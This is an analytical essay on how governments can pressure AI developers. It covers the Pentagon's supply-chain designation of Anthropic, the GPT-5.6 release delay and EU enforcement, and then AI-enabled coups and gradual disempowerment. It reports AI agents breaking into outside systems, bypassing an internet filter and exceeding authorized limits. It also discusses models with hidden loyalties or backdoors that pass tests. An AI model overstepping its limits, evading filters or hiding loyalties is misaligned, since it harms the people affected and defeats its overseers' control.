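Export controls bar companies from sending certain technology abroad without a license. US rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so they can affect a company's customers and staff at home. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, citing national security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. The government probably used export rules, since Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has talked about using them "again" on an uncooperative company. Such an order can cut a developer off from much of its market, but it can't make the developer build anything.

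A government can also require companies to get a license or comply with safety rules before they sell a model in its territory. These requirements affect only companies that want to sell there, and they usually apply after the model has been built. The European Union has such a law for the most capable models. The United States does not, although its voluntary reviews have started to resemble one.

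Finally, officials can just ask. A request needs no legal authority and takes effect as soon as the company agrees. The company can refuse, but it may worry that the same officials could use the other four levers against it. If it gives in, there is usually no order for a court to review.

### The contract and the ultimatum

The US government began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

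Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but it was otherwise willing to do military work. Amodei told the Pentagon that it could use Claude to automate missile defense, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

The Pentagon held that it should be able to use what it buys for anything the law allows. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who was very critical of the Pentagon's methods, called this a legitimate principle in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*. Elected governments answer for military decisions, and a commander can't plan an operation around a supplier's terms of service. But the law can permit things that nobody could do when legislators wrote it. For instance, American agencies can already buy some location data about citizens without a warrant,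 and an AI model could combine such records on a scale that no team of analysts could manage.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). If Anthropic refused, it could lose the contract. Officials also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get wider use of Claude without the company's consent. On February 25, the Pentagon asked contractors, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin, how much they relied on Anthropic, KFGO reported.

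Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential. An army can depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it, so the threats did not quite contradict each other. But the two measures would have conflicted in practice, because one would have removed Claude from military systems and the other would have kept it there.

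Anthropic refused on February 26. The following day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was narrower than the announcement. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). On that reading, a company that made both fighter jets and airliners could still use Claude for the airliners.

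### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The definitions in the table come from Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
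| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final decision | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally in March and permanently in August. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), it could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public. It could not, for example, retaliate by telling contractors to avoid unrelated business with the company.

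The Washington court had declined in April to suspend the other designation, because a suspension would have made the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. In September the majority found that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable. The government cited Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. Steptoe reports that the majority thought this concern reasonable whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

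Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the government's evidence. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that standard, almost any AI developer could be a risk, since they all train their models and most send updates.

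The two courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from the same record. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The Washington majority found that they had acted only because the company refused a contract term. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that if the appeals court's view prevails, an agency will be able to exclude an American supplier whose restrictions interfere with its operations. As a buyer, the government would then have much more power over companies than a normal customer has.

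Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In their filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced the designation before finding reasons for it. They also warned that developers would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to exclusion. That may overstate the danger, because developers have other customers who want safeguards. The concern is more serious for models made specially for the military.

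Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the administration opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins in the full court or the Supreme Court, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

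### How much each side needed the other

Hegseth had given the Pentagon until late August to stop using Claude, but it did not announce that it had done so until October 5. People familiar with the matter said it had been using Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude was part of Maven, the Palantir system that organizes much of the military's intelligence, and helped analysts identify possible targets using data from satellite images and drone footage. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

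The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other developers were willing to replace it. OpenAI announced an agreement shortly after the designation. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, by Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that OpenAI claimed to have secured every safety term Anthropic had wanted and more. Either the Pentagon had granted OpenAI the limits it was punishing Anthropic for requesting, or the claim was false and OpenAI had accepted weaker limits to win the business. Google and xAI also signed contracts during the dispute. The Pentagon would have been in a much weaker position if all four companies had insisted on the same two restrictions.

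Anthropic had little need for the Pentagon's money, since the whole contract was worth about 0.6 percent of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The designation threatened far more revenue, because large defense contractors also buy AI. Even so, investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November, after the company had lost in Washington.

Anthropic's relations with the White House were better than the lawsuits suggest. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's announcement. The former officials' filing also cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity, so the government may want to use Claude again.

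The Pentagon got rid of a supplier it distrusted, at some cost, but never got Claude without the two restrictions, as it had originally asked.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave in to a much milder approach. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 but postponed the full public launch at the government's request. At first only a small group of vetted partners got access, and OpenAI told the government who they were. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

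Trump's executive order of that month had set out a more limited, voluntary system, under which developers would offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order did not require OpenAI to show officials its customer list. Altman said that thorough safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step and hoped for a wider release within weeks.

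OpenAI had several reasons to cooperate. It had seen what happened to Anthropic in February, and the order on foreign nationals had come earlier in June. It had also filed confidentially to go public, so it was a bad time to fight the government. This doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, because its executives may have shared the government's concern about cyberattacks. A delay of a few weeks is also a fairly small concession, and a company that accepts one might still refuse to cancel a model.

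### A voluntary accord and a new task force

The administration continued to rely on cooperation in the autumn. On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities with strong internal controls, create teams for this work under the oversight of an independent committee, and work with independent outside auditors (iDNES.cz, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

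Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, in which the Force is supposed to settle how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules.

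Its leaders still warned developers, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate fixes. Michael is building a system for developers to report break-ins, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and similar problems. The system could be very useful, since officials otherwise depend on the press or company announcements. Anthropic would use it to report its failures to a senior official of the department it is suing.

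On December 3, administration officials met the six signatories and agreed on a timetable. By December 31, each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA.

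These commitments are more specific than the original accord, and breaking one would at least embarrass the company. Companies also hire and pay their own financial auditors, but the law sets accounting standards and punishes false statements, whereas the AI companies will mostly set the standards that their new auditors check.

The Justice Department created a separate task force on November 5. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. The task force's main purpose is therefore to protect developers' technology, not to supervise the developers.

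### What the European Commission can order

The European Union relies on a law, the AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and tell its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue was about $140 million for 2025 and will be more than $1 billion for 2026.

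Unlike the accord, these powers work even if a developer is on bad terms with whoever is in office, but they depend on its wanting to sell in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-interpreting model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A developer could do the same with a frontier model, though it would lose a large market. The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

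The Commission can learn about a large model early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of finding out that training will take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models pass. But the strongest penalties restrict access to the European market, so the Commission would have much less power over a company that trained a model in Texas only for its own researchers.

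### Who stops a training run

The developers that paused frontier model training in 2026 chose to do so themselves. In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever succeeds. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models broke into the systems of real organizations during badly configured tests.

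OpenAI's precautions did not prevent another failure on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reports emerged later that month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

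These pauses were costly, so they are good evidence that the companies took the incidents seriously. But each followed an accident, and the companies decided for themselves how long to wait and what counted as fixed.

Some AI company leaders want help deciding how fast to develop the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. More than 1,100 employees also asked for public help in setting the pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed and suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

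Companies have two practical reasons to want the government involved. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Ramp's data show that businesses are quick to try a new supplier. If rivals agree among themselves to slow down, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. A government could remove both problems by setting a common rule or approving an agreement. Executives may also have less admirable motives, since a slowdown would benefit whichever company was ahead when it began.

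### Unable or unwilling?

One interpretation of events in 2026 is that companies still make the decisions. Developers chose when to stop and restart training, and OpenAI could have refused to delay GPT-5.6. The Pentagon, one of the world's most powerful customers, could not get a single company to drop two restrictions. No American law plainly lets an official halt a training run because the model might be dangerous, so members of Congress have proposed bills to create that power.

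On the other reading, the government has hardly tried to direct AI companies, and the accord is voluntary because the White House wanted it that way. The government cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models with one order, and it won in the appeals court after accusing an American company of being a security risk. Trump has said the country is "not going to be putting on brakes". An administration that wanted to slow AI down could restrict the supply of chips, or ask Congress for a licensing law that several leading developers might well support.

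The second reading better explains what happened to the sale and use of models. Officials who wanted to limit who could use a model usually succeeded, and quickly. The first reading is more convincing about what happens inside the companies. Officials have not shown that they can make a developer build something it objects to, and they often learn about a dangerous training run only after the developer has dealt with it. New legal powers would help officials compel developers only up to a point, since reluctant researchers can leave. They would help much more with detecting dangerous runs, by giving inspectors the right to see a run while it is under way.

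The Chinese government has more control over its companies than the US government has over American ones. A US president who wanted a training run stopped next week would probably have to ask the head of the company to stop it. If the company refused, the president could turn to the cloud company that owned the chips, but might need a new law to order either company to act.

### What a Democratic Congress could change

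Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and Engadget expects them to investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years. From January, their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. They could ask for OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which would help show whether the company really obtained the limits that Anthropic was refused. They could also ask officials how they decided which customers would get GPT-5.6.

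New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto a law that let regulators block models. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters would have a better chance attaching a narrower measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him. A clause limiting FASCSA exclusions to hostile suppliers would settle the legal question in Anthropic's case for future disputes, whatever the courts decide. Another could require developers to report serious incidents within a few days, as the Force's leaders say they want.

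Even without new laws, the change may affect how companies respond to informal requests. Until now developers have had to worry mainly about displeasing the White House, but from January they may also have to explain under oath to a hostile committee why they agreed to a request.

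## How each path would change who holds power

Congress, the White House and half a dozen companies can all obstruct one another because none of them controls all the best models. Merging the companies would change that. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralizing as the US government merging the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Only one organization would then do pre-training, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities.

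They call the piece a rough research note and say it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good by putting too much power in one place.

### Racing

Companies racing to reach AGI first have a reason to neglect safety. A single American project would have no domestic rivals, though teams inside it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think ending the race between companies would improve safety less than it seems, because regulation could also restrain them and competition sometimes helps safety. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may win customers with a safer product.

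Customers have not rewarded safety much so far. A commenter on the essay later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. A co-author agreed and had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, though probably also better than six.

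Centralizing American AI development could ease or intensify the race with China. A single project that pooled the country's chips might get far enough ahead to slow down as its models became dangerous. But China could pool its own chips in response. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, and if the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, pausing would be politically hard. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect centralizing to intensify the race. Another commenter noted that a government could instead centralize to make AI safer, but they thought this much less likely.

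Another objection is that more projects mean more chances of a catastrophe. A commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned AIs, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people want. If each project has an independent 5 percent risk of producing a catastrophic one, the risk that at least one of five projects does so is about 23 percent.

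One reply was that more projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem, and that a single company with a reliable solution could share it or set an example that others would have to follow. Another was that a misaligned AI with no rivals is more worrying than one surrounded by powerful systems that work properly. The 23 percent figure is probably too high, because developers train similar models in similar ways and would tend to succeed or fail together. The main disagreement is about whether good AI systems could contain a bad one. The commenter thinks attacking is much easier than defending, and if that is right, extra projects are dangerous even when most of them succeed.

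### Theft

Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, because it would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the intelligence agencies. But they think China would try harder to steal them and start earlier, because a merger would show how important the United States considered AGI. The project could also grow larger than the companies it replaced combined. If a crash program with 1,000 employees took over from three companies with 100 each, spies would have more than three times as many people to bribe or trick.

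Some commenters thought this underrated the problem of the weakest link. If three companies have equally good models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. One commenter supposed that an attack on a single project would succeed half the time, while attacks on three companies would each succeed a third of the time, because the attacker would have to divide its effort. The chance that at least one of the three attacks succeeds is then about 70 percent. In this invented example, the three companies together would be as safe as the single project only if the chance of a successful attack on each fell to about 21 percent.

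The authors answered that several projects do not have to be as secure as one, only secure enough, and that the government could probably protect between two and five of them very well. This is reasonable if the government actually protects them, for example through the security law Rob Wiblin suggested. Without such a measure, the commenters have the better argument, and security is the strongest reason to prefer a single project.

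### Power in one place

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about what a project without competitors could do. A company with rivals has to sell its best models or lose customers, but a single project could keep its best model and sell the public a weaker one. Fewer outside experts would be able to recognize misconduct, and none would work for a competitor with a reason to expose it. The project would also be closer to the president, who can give far more attention to one organization than to six.

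The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports them. The managers of a state project would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms, criticize the government publicly or sue it. Competition left Anthropic free to refuse, but it also made the refusal easier for the Pentagon to get around, because other developers were willing to take Anthropic's place.

The number of developers can also be a poor guide to how widely power is spread. China has many AI companies and robot makers, but the Communist Party can pressure all of them. American developers would be less independent than they looked if they all needed the same administration's permission to release models or buy chips.

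One reader objected that the argument assumes AI itself is unlikely to take over, since if it did, it would hardly matter which people had been in charge. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their readers do. They replied that even a more pessimistic person should not assume that centralizing would help, because it could speed up the race with China. They also think some dictatorships could be worse than extinction, which many people would reject.

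Davidson and Hadshar disagree with people who think the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one developer anyway. If training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs. The market is too small for a second developer only when revenue is less than double the cost. OpenAI's recent losses suggest that the market may not support as many frontier developers as it has now, but having two or three would still be very different from having one.

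### One trainer and many sellers

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a compromise that would centralize only pre-training and safety testing. The project doing this work would have to share its models with private companies. A longer version in the comments calls for more than five such companies, which would adapt the models for hospitals, banks or schools and compete to sell them. The project could not sell anything, lobby politicians or try to influence public opinion.

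This would end the domestic race to train larger models while still giving customers a choice of suppliers. It would also help with safety, since officials who saw a warning sign would need to pause only one training program.

But the project would always get the newest model first, and in the longer version it would also use AI agents for its own research. A ban on using them for other purposes would do little unless outsiders could see what the project was doing and stop it. Davidson and Hadshar had not seen any design that was nearly strong enough. They point out that a company shares its products because it needs customers, whereas a state project would share them only as long as its leaders kept to the policy.

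A government could also limit a leader's advantage without a merger. It could require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used to train its best model. Rivals would then never be very far behind. But more organizations would hold powerful weights, which would bring back the problem of theft.

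### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Hadshar, Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, examines the extreme case, an illegal seizure of power. Someone attempting this normally needs help from soldiers, police, officials and technicians, and may fail if enough of them refuse, but advanced AI could do their work.

A president could gain power by replacing government staff with AI systems that are loyal to him instead of to the law. He could introduce them in the tax office and the intelligence agencies, and later in the army, and present each step as a way to save money. He would start with a great advantage, because he already has the legal authority to command the armed forces and needs only to remove the people who might refuse his orders.

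The head of an AI company has no army, but he could use AI to replace employees who might object to his plans. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were able to force the board to take Sam Altman back because the company could not function without them. If AI systems had been doing the employees' jobs, the outcome would have depended on whether those systems followed the board or Altman.

The loyalty could also be hidden. A model might pass every test and still give advice that subtly favored one person, or it might have a backdoor that changes its behavior when it receives a secret signal. A company head is in the best position to arrange this, because his own staff train the models. If the army then bought them, he would have hidden influence over its weapons. The models could also pass the loyalty on to later models they helped train. A president would need accomplices inside a developer, and they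 would be easier to find if the government ran the only project. Competition makes outside experts more likely to find the hidden loyalty, but Davidson and Hadshar concede that it can also give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks.

Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. The group could then plan, break into computers and design weapons better than the people trying to stop it. A company has exclusive access to each new model until its release. A president could get the same advantage by running his own project or by having a company delay a release. Delaying a release for safety reasons can also have this effect. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, a few organizations had a tool that nobody else could use. A head start of a few weeks with that model would not let anyone overthrow a government.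 But if AI could do most AI research, a head start of a few months might create a very large gap in capability.

To guard against these dangers, developers can train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, and outside experts can test them for hidden loyalties. Armies can buy from several developers so that one corrupted model does not control every weapon. Legislators and courts can have capable AI of their own.

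Robots cannot yet replace an army. The ground robots in Ukraine mostly need a person to steer them, and even an autonomous force would need people to repair and refuel it. A fully automated coup is therefore unlikely in the next few years. But coup plotters have often needed only a few units in the capital, so robots could help them seize power long before an army had automated most of its work.

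AI could also make coups harder. Soldiers often obey illegal orders, but a well-trained model might refuse them every time. A coup plotter would also have to trust machines that he had put beyond most people's control, and if they were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and his attempt to become dictator would also make an AI takeover more likely.

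### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well because people can vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and because governments and companies need their work. That need gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it.

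In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most production therefore depends on people's work, and most of it is meant for people who earned their money by working. If machines did the work, most of the income that now goes to workers would go to the machines' owners, and companies would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted.

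A government that depends on workers' taxes loses money when workers are ill, badly educated or on strike. If it got most of its money from a few AI companies instead, it would still have to face voters, but it would have a much stronger reason to keep those companies happy.

This outcome doesn't require any executive or official to want it. A company that insists on having people check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. The winners can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that favor further automation. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that machines may soon do, which makes it harder to return to human workers later. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

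They distinguish two degrees of loss. In the milder case, people might become richer while their influence shrank. If the economy grew twentyfold and household incomes only doubled, households' share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it had been. In the worse case, AI companies and their machines would outbid people for land and energy, and some people might be unable to afford basic necessities in a very wealthy economy.

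In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this with the "resource curse". The rulers of some oil-rich countries neglect their citizens because the state's money comes from oil rather than from taxing people's work. Drago and Laine fear AI could have the same effect on companies and governments everywhere.

Drago and Laine expect the change to begin in large offices. In their example, an AI system costs $10,000 a year and does a junior employee's work 20 percent faster and 10 percent better. At first, most companies would hire fewer junior employees. Layoffs would follow later, perhaps during a recession, and would spread upward to managers as the systems improved. Eventually a few companies might have no human employees, though Drago and Laine say this is the most speculative part of their argument. They also accept that regulation, unions, high costs and cautious managers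 could slow the process.

They also worry that AI could reduce social mobility. Today, a talented person without money can move up by doing valuable work. If AI did that work better, wealth would depend mainly on what people already owned, and the families and companies that were ahead when the transition began might stay ahead.

The employment figures show little sign of this so far. Very few firms in the Census survey reported cutting jobs because of AI, although a firm that only hired fewer beginners might not have reported a cut.

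### Would people push back?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks these accounts leave out most of what people would do in response. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In their account, every feedback loop makes the problem worse. He argues that people would also organize against AI, elect different governments and restrict the technology, which could slow or reverse the trend.

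Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could cause a political crisis long before machines have taken most jobs. He calls such a crisis a "social singularity".

Events in 2026 fit his view fairly well. The public's worry about the speed of AI, the bills in Congress and the call by AI company employees for help in setting the pace all came while AI had caused few reported job losses.

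Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They replied that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. History is also a weak guide here, because when workers and citizens resisted earlier technologies, employers still needed their labor and governments still needed their taxes and military service. Strikes would lose that leverage if nobody needed the strikers' work. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth and unopposed decline, but people would have to resist while employers or governments still depended on them.

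Another objection is that people can keep political power even when the state depends less on their work or taxes. Pensioners do not work, but few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with generous public services. Both examples show that good institutions can protect people who are not economically necessary, or whose taxes are not the state's only income. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, so neither case shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody's work or taxes.

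This is also why state payments, however generous, would not fully replace the influence people get from work. A government can stop a payment, but an employer that needs its workers has to keep paying them.

### Which refusal weakens first

The four adoption routes differ in the order in which people would lose the ability to refuse. The table's safeguards for armies and civil services come mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups*, and those for firms and households from Drago and Laine.

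| Who automates first | Which refusal weakens first | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Armies | Soldiers refuse to use force against citizens | Weapons from several suppliers that reject unlawful orders, with outside tests for hidden loyalties |
| Civil services | Officials refuse, delay or expose an illegal instruction | AI that follows the law, with oversight by legislators and courts |
| Firms | Workers strike, resign or report misconduct | AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them |
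| Households | Customers refuse to buy from a company | AI assistants loyal to their user and not to the seller |

The army's ability to refuse orders matters most because other kinds of refusal depend on it. A court can rule against a president, but someone has to enforce the ruling. Workers can strike, but a ruler with an obedient army could try to force them back to work. He would still need their labor, as past dictators did, so automating the army first would leave people some power until firms automated too.

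Officials often refuse orders quietly. In 1972 President Nixon's staff gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of political enemies to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing with it. If a program had chosen whom to audit, the White House might have needed only one cooperative person with access to it.

When firms automate first, workers lose bargaining power while soldiers and officials are still human. Many soldiers and officials would have relatives who had lost their jobs, so a government would have good reason to respond. AI that helps workers could preserve more of their influence, but a firm will choose it only if it is profitable, either on its own or because of laws or taxes.

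Household automation looks the least dangerous, since a robot that folds laundry does not reduce the power of soldiers or judges. Software poses a greater risk. For example, a boycott works because many people choose a different product, and it could fail if they let an AI assistant do their shopping and its developer favored the boycotted company. An assistant that put its user's choices first would prevent this, but developers that earn money from sellers have a reason not to offer one.

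So far, firms and households have adopted AI much faster than armies have let it decide when to use force, which is the safer order. The Pentagon's plans for millions of attack drones could change that order, depending on how much autonomy the drones have.

### An unlawful order

Suppose a president who is about to lose a vote in parliament orders a military unit to keep the members out of the building. The order is plainly illegal.

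In a human unit, an order might pass through a general, a colonel, a major and a captain before it reached the soldiers. Any of these officers could refuse, ask for the order in writing, call a lawyer or move slowly. If each had a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal would be 59 percent. Even if all four passed the order on, the soldiers could still refuse.

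Something similar happened in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag the lawmakers out. They did not, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

An officer's refusal does not always stop an order. In 1989 the commander of China's 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and the army cleared the streets without him, killing hundreds of people or more. A president who can choose among many units, or replace an officer within an hour, only needs to find enough people who will obey.

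Now suppose the unit consists of 200 armed robots that all run the same model. If the model obeys anyone with the correct codes, a person who has them can order the robots to surround the parliament, and the robots will do it within minutes. Only the technicians who maintain the robots could interfere, and they may not learn of the order in time.

If developers have trained the model to reject unlawful orders, all 200 robots may refuse, which is more than most human units could guarantee. But if the model accepted such an order, all of them would obey. If the model had a 20 percent chance of refusing, like each of the officers, the order would go ahead 80 percent of the time, because there would be only one decision instead of four. Buying robots from several developers would help, unless the president could just send the most obedient ones.

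The president could also tell the developer to remove the restriction. That would take time and require engineers, who could refuse as the soldiers once did. But there would be far fewer engineers than soldiers, and if AI systems did most of the engineering, there might be nobody who could refuse. If the robots had a hidden loyalty to the president, the president would not need to ask anyone to remove the restriction, because the robots would obey the real order even though they had refused it in every test.

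A model that refuses too readily is also dangerous. Armed attackers might really be heading for the parliament, and the president might have a lawful reason to close it. A robot with only a camera and a written order could not easily tell whether this was the case. The designers could require a second approval from the speaker or a judge before robots used force near the building, but in a real attack people could die during the delay.

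The Pentagon made a similar argument about Claude when it said that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. Its demand for "any lawful use" would not have covered an order like this one. But the government would have decided what was lawful, and in this case the head of the government is giving the order.

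## Public stakes in AI companies and the income from automation

Governments could spread the income from automation more widely by taxing the companies or by making the public a part-owner. The roboticist Hans Moravec preferred taxes. In his 1998 book *Robot*, fully automated companies compete to please human customers while humanity enjoys a long retirement. People own these companies "only nominally", according to *Robots* (1999), a review in The Futurist.

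### Moravec's retirement for everyone

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, had already explained why automation would need such an arrangement. Barbers and waiters earn money from farm and factory workers and spend it on food and goods. If robots, which don't buy haircuts or restaurant meals, replaced the farm and factory workers, money would build up in the companies, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still have money, and everyone else might have to live by serving them, as commoners served feudal lords. Moravec thought voters would reject this.

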